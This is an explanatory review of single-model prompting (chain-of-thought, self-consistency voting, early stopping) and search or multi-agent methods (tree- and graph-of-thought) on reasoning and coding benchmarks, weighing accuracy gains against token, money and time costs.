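# Single-model prompting and multi-agent collaboration on reasoning and coding benchmarks: accuracy gains and their costs

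## The methods, the benchmarks and the costs being compared

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can answer a question at once, write out its reasoning first, attempt the question several times and take a vote, or run as a group of copies that read and criticise each other's work. Researchers have proposed many such arrangements since 2022, usually with evidence that they improve accuracy on some standard test. They nearly always require more computation too, sometimes tenfold or more. Researchers mainly disagree about whether the gain comes from the arrangement itself or just from the extra computation.

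### Tokens, calls and sampling

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input text is the prompt, and one prompt together with the model's response is a model call. Each model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Text doesn't carry over between calls automatically, so for a later call to build on an earlier one, the surrounding program has to copy the earlier text into the new prompt, and the user pays for the model to read it again.

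At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how the program chooses among them. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeated calls give much the same answer. At higher temperatures it chooses less probable tokens more often, so the answers vary more. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, tested a small open model on 100 grade-school maths problems. Greedy decoding solved 58. Drawing four samples per problem at temperature 0.4 and keeping the most common answer solved 62, a difference that could easily be due to chance on so few problems (p = 0.48). At least one sample was correct on 79 problems, so on 17 of them the model produced a correct answer but the vote chose a different one. Much of what more elaborate methods add is meant to close this kind of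 gap.

### From a single prompt to a team

In rough order of added machinery, the main methods are these:

- In input-output prompting, the user asks for the answer directly, with no request for reasoning.
- In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer.
- Self-consistency samples several chains of thought independently and takes the most common answer.
- Tree-of-thought generates partial solutions, scores them and searches over them as branches of a tree.
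- Graph-of-thought uses a graph instead, so that the program can also merge partial solutions and refine them.
- A single agent is a model instance with its own instructions and context, often with tools such as a command line, that acts in a loop.
- A multi-agent system has two or more agents, at least one of which reads what another wrote, or a coordinator that combines their outputs.

Reasoning models blur the start of this list, since their developers have trained them to produce a long chain of thought unprompted.

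A method is multi-agent if its agents read each other's output, regardless of how many calls or models it uses. In a debate, several agents answer, read each other's answers and revise. This is multi-agent even though it might take only ten calls and the agents can be five copies of one model. A tree search can make a hundred calls without any agents, because one program holds the tree and each call proposes or scores a step and then ends. Kaliaperumal calculates the score of a router that sends each benchmark to whichever of two models does better on it. The router uses two models but isn't multi-agent, because neither model sees the other's output.

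Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, define an agent as $\mathcal{A}_i(\cdot) = \mathcal{M}(\pi_i, \cdot)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is a base model, possibly the same one for every agent, and $\pi_i$ is a prompt that gives agent $i$ its role. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count agents by "reasoning locus". A system has one agent if one model instance controls a single sequential loop, no matter which tools it uses or how often it reflects on its own work.

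These definitions agree on clear cases but differ on borderline ones. One of the workflows that Li and colleagues call multi-agent has a "reasoner" write a solution and a "reviser" criticise and rewrite it. Kim and colleagues count a model that criticises its own draft inside one loop as a single agent. The computation in the two cases could be almost identical, differing only in the role prompt and the separate context. Kim and colleagues also count "independent" teams as multi-agent, although the members never exchange messages and a final step merges their outputs. On a question that needs no tools, such a team would be hard to distinguish from self-consistency. A reported gain for "multi-agent" methods may therefore involve no conversation, so it is worth checking the topology, meaning who sends messages to whom, before attributing the gain to communication.

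### What the benchmarks contain

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Seven of them account for much of the evidence.

GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them in the test set. In an invented example, a baker makes 96 rolls, packs them in bags of eight and sells each bag for $5, and the model must work out how much money she takes in. Scoring compares the final number with the correct one (60) and ignores the reasoning. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is scored the same way but is much harder. It is a contest for strong American high-school students, with two papers a year of 15 questions each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median contestant gets between four and six questions right, according to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models.

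MMLU and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects with about 16,000 questions, as *GIM* (2026) describes it, and each has four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, in biology, chemistry and physics. Its creators kept questions that expert validators answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts did. One sample question on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. The scoring program looks for a letter in a set phrase. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, so some models score below random guessing. An extra agent could therefore raise a method's score just by correcting the format of the final line.

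The remaining three benchmarks test programming. A HumanEval problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the rest. MBPP ("Mostly Basic Python Problems") has about a thousand tasks, each with a description of a sentence or two and three tests. In both, the scorer runs the model's code against unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the output is right for particular inputs.

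Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is a real issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model has to edit the project's code to resolve it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model earns credit only if the edited code passes every hidden test, including tests that the original code failed and tests that it already passed. Kim and colleagues class tasks of this kind as agentic because the model must interact repeatedly with an environment, gather information as it works and adapt to feedback. They class GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval as static.

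Scores on agentic benchmarks also depend on the scaffold, meaning the prompts, code, tools and control flow around the model. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and 76.4% in OpenAI's own Codex. The scores differ by 6.2 points, although the model was nominally the same and the number of agents did not change.

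### How much room is left

Most of these tests are now close to saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the top models and those models are near the highest level observed. The leading scores on Vals AI's pages were 98.1% on AIME in April 2026, and 95.5% on GPQA-Diamond and 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in September. Vals AI has archived all three and no longer runs them on new models. On MMLU, Kaliaperumal reports a rise from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 91.8% for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, but that developers can omit scores for reasons other than saturation. *Benchmarking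 at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) reports that scores on GSM8K took about three years to pass 90%. Akhtar and colleagues give HumanEval as an example of rapid saturation. MBPP was not among the 60 benchmarks they studied, but its tasks are about as simple, so it probably has little room left for improvement either.

Their headline count of 29 out of 60 benchmarks with high or very high saturation depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models' scores by its standard error to get $R$, and define a saturation index $S = \exp(-R^2)$. But they calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of test questions instead of the number itself. For MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with top scores between 98.2% and 99.2%, this gives an index of 0.92. Using all 500 problems would cut the standard error from 3.4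 points to 0.7 and the index to about 0.14, which is "low" on their scale. This change leaves the ranking of benchmarks fairly stable, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation category. For readers interested in prompting methods, the top scores themselves are more useful than the index.

If one model already solves 97% of a benchmark, a team can add at most three points, so a tie at that level is weak evidence that teams are useless. The room for improvement depends on the model. Newer models get nearly everything right on the Vals AI AIME test, but the November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 11.9%, so experiments with older or smaller models had plenty of room for improvement.

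Scores on small benchmarks are also imprecise. AIME has thirty questions a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. For a model at 85%, the standard error of a single run is about 6.5 points on thirty questions, 2.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 1 on GSM8K. Vals AI ran each model eight times on AIME for this reason, which averages out random variation between runs but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few questions.

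Some problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, and running the benchmark more times cannot correct for that. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests, for example, require a function name that the issue never mentions. A model that failed all the flawed problems and solved everything else would score roughly 84%, yet the top models score well above 90%. They may be guessing better what the hidden tests require. Memorization probably contributes too, since every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce original fixes or details of problem statements for certain tasks.

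### What counts as cost

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, and output tokens usually cost several times as much. Thinking tokens are those the model generates for intermediate reasoning, excluding the final answer, and providers generally bill them as output. Vals AI tested Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking off and on, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens in both cases.

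| Benchmark | Extended thinking | Accuracy | Tokens per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | off | 79.6% | 1,960 | 14 s |
| GPQA-Diamond | on | 85.9% | 10,490 | 2 min 19 s |
| AIME | off | 76.9% | 1,310 | 17 s |
| AIME | on | 95.4% | 17,740 | 3 min 32 s |

If the extra tokens are all output, the 6.3-point gain on GPQA-Diamond costs about 21 cents more per question, and the 18.5-point gain on AIME costs about 41 cents more. The "off" rows also include some reasoning, because the prompts included an instruction to work step by step in both settings, so the table compares short reasoning with long reasoning.

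Methods can rank differently depending on whether they are compared by tokens, money or time. In Vals AI's results for SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol scored within 0.2 points of each other. DeepSeek V4 Pro used about 50% more tokens per task (764,000 compared with 512,000) but cost 10 cents, compared with $1.15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM 5.3 Flash cost 2 cents per task but took over an hour. Dollar figures also become outdated quickly. Kaliaperumal gives the August 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Luna as $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, while Vals AI's September page lists $0.20 and $1.20.

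The number of calls is the easiest cost to count, but it can be quite misleading. In an invented case, a question has 200 tokens and each answer has 500. Ten independent samples need ten calls, 2,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. Five agents that each answer once, read the other four answers and revise once also need ten calls and 5,000 output tokens. But each revision takes in another 2,000 tokens of other agents' text, which brings the input to 12,000 tokens. The samples can also all run at the same time, while the revisions have to wait for the first answers. In a matched-cost comparison, where both methods may use the same amount of a stated resource, these two would therefore be equal on calls or output tokens but unequal on input tokens or elapsed time. Li and colleagues measure cost as the total length of the messages that agents generate, which leaves out the text they read.

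Accuracy gains can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline score. If a single agent solves 20 of 100 problems and a team solves 30, the gain is 10 percentage points, or 50% in relative terms. If the scores were 80 and 90, the gain would still be 10 points but only 12.5% in relative terms. Kim and colleagues summarise their results as ranging from +80.8% on financial reasoning to −70.0% on sequential planning, both relative to a single agent's score. Converting these figures into points requires the baseline, because a relative gain of 80.8% would raise a score of 20% to about 36%, or a score of 50% to about 90%.

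## The case for one model that reasons step by step and votes

The simplest view of scaffolding is that most of its potential benefit comes from having the model write out its reasoning before it answers and attempt the problem more than once. On this view, roles, conversations and search procedures add cost and complexity for little further gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, argue that sampling many answers and voting does about as well as more complicated methods in most cases, with no special prompts or collaboration framework. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, draws a similar lesson from olympiad mathematics, recommending the largest model that fits the hardware, a high temperature and a vote, without prompt tuning. Voting also needs no training and no second model.

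### Writing out the reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting has a few-shot and a zero-shot form. In the few-shot form, the prompt begins with several solved examples that include the working, and the model imitates them. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in the prompt gave only an answer. When the example included the working, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The model reads each intermediate result when generating the next step, so it doesn't have to do the whole calculation at once.

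The zero-shot form needs no examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the model wrote out its reasoning. They then called the model again with the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get an answer in the right format.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight worked examples by hand and used them with models of very different sizes. These are some of their results on GSM8K, with few-shot prompts in both columns:

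| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The gains from step-by-step prompting appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of reasoning, and often did worse than when they answered directly. This threshold probably reflects how developers trained models in 2022 more than the method itself. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters solved 39% of 200 GSM8K problems with a step-by-step prompt.

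A chain of thought also makes the model generate more tokens, so the extra computation alone might explain the gain. Wei and colleagues tested this by having the model write a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy stayed at about the answer-only level, as it did when the model gave its reasoning after the answer. So the content of the steps seems to matter, and they have to come before the answer. The dots are an imperfect control, because a row as long as an equation is shorter than a typical written solution.

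Zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no worked examples, produced gains of similar size. Kojima and colleagues added a sentence asking an early InstructGPT model to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems. Eight worked examples raised it further, to 48.7% and 93.0%, but the model has to read them again for every question. On CommonsenseQA, which mostly tests everyday knowledge, the step-by-step sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. These prompts improve accuracy less in reasoning models.

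### Sampling several chains

A model can usually reach the same answer through many different chains of thought. If $q$ is the question, $r$ a chain and $a$ an answer, the total probability of the answer is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, r).$$

Suppose that in the apple problem the model's most probable chain, with probability 0.30, leaves out the lunch and gives 23 + 6 = 29. Four other chains, each worded differently, have probability 0.15 each and all reach 9. Greedy decoding follows a single chain, roughly the most probable one, so it gives 29. But the total probability of 9 is 0.60, twice that of 29.

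There are too many possible chains to add up, so self-consistency estimates the sum from a sample. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The program extracts the final answer from each sampled chain, ignores the reasoning and counts the votes.

Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its solution made almost no difference. On GSM8K, PaLM scored 74.4% with equal votes and 74.1% with votes weighted by length-adjusted probability.

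Wang and colleagues compared a majority vote over 40 sampled solutions with a single greedy chain of thought. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% and that of a GPT-3 model trained on code from 60.1% to 78.0%, a gain of 17.9 points each. The 137-billion-parameter LaMDA gained 10.6 points and UL2 gained 3.2. PaLM gained less on the ARC-challenge science questions, where it had less room to improve, rising from 85.2% to 88.7%. These gains required 40 solutions per question instead of one, although Wang and colleagues say that five or ten give most of the benefit.

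Voting works better over varied reasoning than over reordered prompts. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the examples in LaMDA's prompt 40 times, decoded greedily each time and took a vote, accuracy on GSM8K was 19.2%. Voting over 40 reasoning chains sampled from one prompt reached 27.7%.

More recent results are similar. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Self-consistency raised accuracy from 64.3% to 68.7%, and the gains levelled off at about ten samples. A multi-agent method did better with a similar amount of compute.

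### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each independent sample is right with probability $p$. A vote over an odd number $n$ of samples is right if more than half of them are:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If each of five independent samples is correct with probability $p = 0.6$, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers are 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, so a majority is correct about 68% of the time. At $p = 0.4$, a majority is correct about 32% of the time. Voting therefore makes the more likely outcome, right or wrong, even more likely. With eleven samples, the figures move further apart, to 75% and 25%.

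With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only a plurality to win. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, a vote of five, with ties broken at random, is right about 60% of the time. The model is no more accurate than in the 40% case above, but its wrong votes are now split among six answers. Voting is therefore better suited to problems with numerical answers, where mistakes tend to scatter. A multiple-choice question has fewer wrong answers, and most mistakes can fall on one tempting option.

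Real benchmarks mix questions that the model usually gets right with questions it usually gets wrong. The table below compares two invented benchmarks with two possible answers per question. In the first, the model has a 62.5% chance of answering each question correctly. In the second, it has an 85% chance on half the questions and a 40% chance on the rest, which also averages 62.5%.

| Votes | Every question at 62.5% | Half at 85%, half at 40% |
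|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 72.5% | 64.5% |
| 21 | 88.1% | 58.7% |
| no limit | 100% | 50% |

With enough samples, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer to each question, so it is right exactly when that answer is correct. A model's average accuracy therefore isn't enough to predict the effect of voting. *PACE* (2026) makes the same point about benchmark averages in general.

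Researchers often describe this problem as correlated errors. If any two samples have correlation $\rho$ in whether they are right, then $n$ samples give a vote share only as stable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nitarach gives the example of eight attempts at $\rho = 0.3$, which count as 2.6. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$, which here is 3.3, however many samples one takes.

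The model draws each sample afresh, so the samples for any single question are independent. Across the benchmark they are correlated, because a correct first sample suggests that the question is easy for this model, so the second will probably be correct too. In the mixed benchmark above, $\rho$ is about 0.22, and five samples count as 2.7 independent ones. Correlation by itself only makes accuracy rise more slowly as samples are added to the vote, as *Odds Law* also shows. The questions that the model is more likely to get wrong than right limit how high accuracy can go.

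Using different models doesn't necessarily remove the correlation between errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of the shortfall may come from giving weaker models an equal vote.

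### What more samples did in practice

The "agents" in Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments are independent samples from one model. For maths and multiple-choice questions, the method picks the most common answer. Two programs rarely match exactly, so on HumanEval it picks the program whose text is most similar to all the others. The table gives accuracy with one sample and with 40. MATH is a set of competition problems that are harder than those in GSM8K.

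| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35% → 59% | 3% → 9% | 42% → 51% | 14% → 18% |
| Llama2-70B | 54% → 74% | 5% → 11% | 55% → 60% | 24% → 33% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% → 85% | 29% → 39% | 59% → 70% | 67% → 73% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo used about 235 tokens per sample on GSM8K, so its 12-point gain required roughly 9,200 extra tokens per question. In the same paper, about 15 samples from the 13-billion-parameter Llama match one from the 70-billion-parameter version. This is useful to someone who can only run the small model, but it takes nearly three times as much computation if the samples are equally long, because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

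Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that weaker models benefit more from voting, but they measure gains as a proportion of the single-sample score. In percentage points, weaker models gained more on GSM8K but not on MATH, where GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 10 points and both Llama models gained 6. Wang and colleagues likewise found small gains in their weakest model; voting helps little when a model almost never finds the right answer.

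Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found that accuracy rose and fell in real data as it did on the mixed benchmark above. They ran GPT-3.5 on four multiple-choice tasks, including fact-checking 500 claims from the AVERITEC dataset. As the number of calls per claim increased from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. On one easy claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more reliable. On one hard claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote was always wrong.

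For two-answer questions of two difficulty levels, they also derive the best number of calls. If a fraction $\alpha$ of questions have accuracy $p_1$ above one half and the rest have accuracy $p_2$ below it, then in the cases where accuracy rises before it falls, the peak is near

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

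For the mixed benchmark in the earlier table, this gives 3.96, which fits the near-tie between three and five votes. Nobody knows these difficulties in advance, so Chen and colleagues estimate them from a small set of questions with known answers.

Voting can also do harm when the sample is small. Yang and colleagues compared a greedy answer with a vote of five, using two models of at most a billion parameters, each at two levels of numerical precision. In each of the eight experiments, the vote corrected some wrong greedy answers (4% to 12.5% of problems) and replaced some correct ones with wrong ones (3% to 10.5%). Accuracy rose by 1.5 to 7 points in seven experiments and fell by 3 points in the other, where the vote harmed 14 problems out of 200 and helped 8, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the harm came from votes where the winning answer had at most two of the five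 samples.

Nitarach tested whether more varied attempts would help on 50 olympiad-level problems from a 2026 competition that allowed one graphics processor and five hours. With eight attempts per problem, the open model gpt-oss-120b solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Giving the attempts different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, produced scores of 38 to 40. Single runs vary by about 1.7 problems, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but a large one is unlikely. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average to 31.0. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the smaller model scored 26 because each attempt had less time to finish.

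Voting misses some of the correct answers the model produces. According to the competition's organisers, 20 attempts by the larger model include at least one correct answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, compared with a score of 39.3 from voting over eight attempts. Some of the difference comes from the additional attempts, and the rest from correct answers that lost the vote. A verifier could recover some of those answers, as unit tests do for code.

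Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied voting to agents that operate websites. At every step, the agent sampled several possible next actions and carried out the most common one. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, sampling 20 actions per step instead of one lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because equivalent actions were worded differently and split the vote.

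### Stopping early

Drawing forty samples is wasteful if the first five all agree. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples that gave the most common answer was a good indicator of whether that answer was correct, and later methods use this share to decide when to stop sampling.

A common rule for deciding when to stop sampling, which Aggarwal and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses only the vote counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two leading answers. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) explains that the rule initially treats every value of the leader's true share of the votes between the two as equally likely. After the votes come in, this share follows a $\text{Beta}(v_1+1, v_2+1)$ distribution, and sampling stops once the probability that the share exceeds one half reaches a chosen threshold. At a 95% threshold, four unanimous samples are enough, because the probability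 is 96.9%. With four votes to one, it is only 89.1%, so sampling continues.

*CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) also takes into account how confident the model is in each answer. Across five reasoning benchmarks, it cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while staying within 0.4 points of full self-consistency. Fewer calls save money but not necessarily time, because 16 samples can run in parallel, while with a stopping rule later calls have to wait for earlier results.

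Yang and colleagues' program instead generates one greedy answer first and takes a vote only if signals such as low token probabilities suggest that voting would help. Compared with always voting, this cut computation by 36% to 79% and kept about 98% of the accuracy, although the uncertainty on the 98% figure is wide.

Stopping rules with strict statistical guarantees save far fewer samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives one that limits the chance of ever stopping on the wrong leader to 5%. The rule needs at least 53 samples, even when they all agree, so it never stops early within the paper's limit of 20. Close votes need many more samples, because halving the gap between the top two answers roughly quadruples the number required. *BARS* (2026) allows the system to refuse to answer in such cases.

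Stopping rules also depend on the honesty of whoever runs them. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) shows that a provider that charges per answer could generate extra answers and make them all look necessary under the rule.

Even a stopping rule with a valid guarantee only identifies the answer that the model gives most often. On the fact-checking claim where GPT-3.5's most common verdict was wrong, leading by 56% to 34%, the rule would eventually stop sampling and very probably certify that wrong verdict.

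## The case for searching over partial solutions

Voting over complete solutions helps little when the model rarely finishes a correct one. In some problems, one bad early step makes success impossible, and a model that writes from left to right usually continues anyway. Advocates of search argue that the program should pause at intermediate points, compare several partial solutions, drop the weak ones and go back if necessary. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) traces this idea to Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who began describing problem-solving as a search through a tree of possibilities in the 1950s.

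"Tree of Thoughts" mainly tests its method on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24, using each number exactly once. When GPT-4 used chain-of-thought prompting, about 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first operation.

### How tree-of-thought works

The designer first decides what counts as a step, or "thought". In the Game of 24 it is one equation, in a crossword one word, and in an essay it could be a whole plan. A state is the problem $x$ together with the thoughts so far, $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$. The model proposes next thoughts using one prompt and scores the resulting states using another. The program samples long thoughts independently but generates several short ones in a single call to avoid duplicates. The model can score each state separately or compare several and vote for the best.

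The breadth-first version keeps at most $b$ states at each level:

1. Start with the problem as the only state.
2. Propose next thoughts from every state kept so far.
3. Score all the new states.
4. Keep the $b$ states with the highest scores and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then write the answer from the best remaining state.

This version never returns to a discarded state, so it can guard against a bad choice only by keeping several states at once. The depth-first version follows the most promising state until it reaches an answer or the score drops to a set threshold. It then returns to the previous state and tries the next-best thought.

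Take the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each operation replaces two numbers with one, so a solution always has three steps. The first call might propose these, among others:

- 4 + 9 = 13, leaving 10, 13 and 13
- 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 9 and 13
- 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4 and 10

The model labels each state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" three times, and the program converts the labels into a score. To choose a label, the model tries a few quick combinations and makes rough judgements of size, for example that 1, 2 and 3 are too small to reach 24. The first state, 10, 13 and 13, can't make 24, but both of the others can lead to a solution. From 4, 4 and 10, the next call might propose 4 + 4 = 8, which leaves 8 and 10 and fails, or 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6. The last step is then 4 × 6 = 24, so the full answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

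### What the search gained, and what it cost

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles that people find relatively hard. In the "best of 100" rows below, a puzzle counts as solved if any of 100 attempts is correct.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output, one answer | 7.3% | at most about $0.03 |
| Chain-of-thought, one chain | 4.0% | at most about $0.07 |
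| Self-consistency, 100 chains | 9.0% | about $0.47 |
| Input-output, best of 100 | 33% | $0.13 |
| Chain-of-thought, best of 100 | 49% | $0.47 |
| Tree-of-thought, keeping 5 states | 74% | $0.74 |

The last three prices are from the paper, and the first three are estimates based on its token counts. Self-consistency has the same estimated price as best-of-100 because both use 100 chains.

Self-consistency did badly because correct answers were usually too rare to win the vote. But voting is unnecessary here, because a few lines of code can check whether an expression uses the right numbers and equals 24. The fairer comparison is with the best of 100 chains, which reduces tree search's advantage from 65 points to 25.

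The search still solved 45% of the puzzles when it kept only one state per level. That version can't return to an alternative it has dropped, so more than half of the gain over a single chain came from scoring several options before each step. Keeping five states added the other 29 points.

The price of tree search is less certain than the table suggests. At GPT-4's 2023 rates of $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens, the paper's token counts match its prices for the two best-of-100 methods, but for tree search they give only $0.37, not the listed $0.74. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, ran tree search for about $1.60 per puzzle and solved 76%. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) presents a search that solves 81% with 15,300 tokens per puzzle. It describes this as fewer than tree-of-thought needs, although Yao and colleagues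 counted only 6,900. At $0.74, one tree search costs as much as about 157 independent chains, which probably wouldn't close a 25-point gap. At $1.60, it costs as much as about 340, and the advantage of search is harder to judge.

Gains on the other tasks were mixed. In one, GPT-4 had to write a four-paragraph passage whose paragraphs ended in four given sentences. Tree search raised the average coherence score, which GPT-4 itself assigned on a scale of 1 to 10, from 6.93 with chain-of-thought to 7.56, but raised the cost per passage from $0.07 to $0.32. In 100 blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the tree-search passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times. However, having the model revise a directly written passage up to five times, without tree search, scored 7.67. On samples of 100 questions each, tree search scored higher than chain-of-thought on GSM8K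 (90% to 86%) and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions (83% to 82%), but differences that small could be due to chance.

### Merging as well as branching

In a tree, two good partial solutions on different branches can't be combined. *Graph of Thoughts* (Besta, Blach and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction by treating thoughts as points in a graph, with an arrow from each thought to any later thought that uses it. The program can generate several new thoughts from one, merge several into one, or have the model refine a thought by rewriting it. It can also score thoughts and keep the best.

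The main example in "Graph of Thoughts" is sorting a long list of digits, which GPT-3.5 often got wrong by including too many or too few copies of a digit. Given 64 digits, a program might split them into four lists of 16 and have the model sort each one several times. It keeps the best attempt at each list, has the model merge the sorted lists in pairs until one remains, and then asks it to fix any remaining mistakes. The error score is the number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order plus, for each digit, the difference between how often it appears in the input and in the output. If the input is 3, 1, 3, 0 and the output is 0, 1, 3, the order is right but one 3 is missing, so the score is 1. Ordinary code calculates this score, so the example doesn't test whether a model can judge its own work.

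At 128 digits, the graph method's median error was about 62% lower than tree-of-thought's, and its cost was more than 31% lower. Besta and colleagues also tested a deeper, narrower tree that cost about as much as the graph. The graph was barely better than this tree at 32 digits, but its median error was 61% lower at 64 digits and 69% lower at 128. Compared with a single chain of thought, the graph method reduced the median error at 64 digits by about 65%, but it cost much more.

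Besta and colleagues attribute these gains to splitting the task into easier parts. The user must work out the split and write the whole sequence of operations before the run begins, so the model benefits from a person's knowledge of merge sort. The results are therefore good evidence for dividing up long tasks, but weaker evidence about whether a model can find a useful graph for itself.

Besta and colleagues also make a theoretical argument for graphs, based on two quantities. Latency is the number of steps needed to reach the final thought, and volume is the number of earlier thoughts that could have contributed to it. Suppose a method produces $N$ thoughts and branches $k$ ways. The examples in the table use $k = 4$ and $N$ between 21 and 26.

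| Method | Latency | Volume | Example: steps | Example: earlier thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | $N$ | $N$ | 25 | 25 |
| $k$ independent chains | $N/k$ | $N/k$ | 6 | 6 |
| Tree | $\log_k N$ | $O(\log_k N)$ | 2 | 2 |
| Graph that splits and merges | $\log_k N$ | $N$ | 4 | 25 |

Each thought in a chain can build on all the earlier ones, but the thoughts have to be generated one at a time. A tree allows many branches to be developed at once, but each final answer builds only on its own branch. The graph in the example expands from one thought to four, then 16, then merges them back to four and finally one, so the last thought can draw on all the others after four steps.

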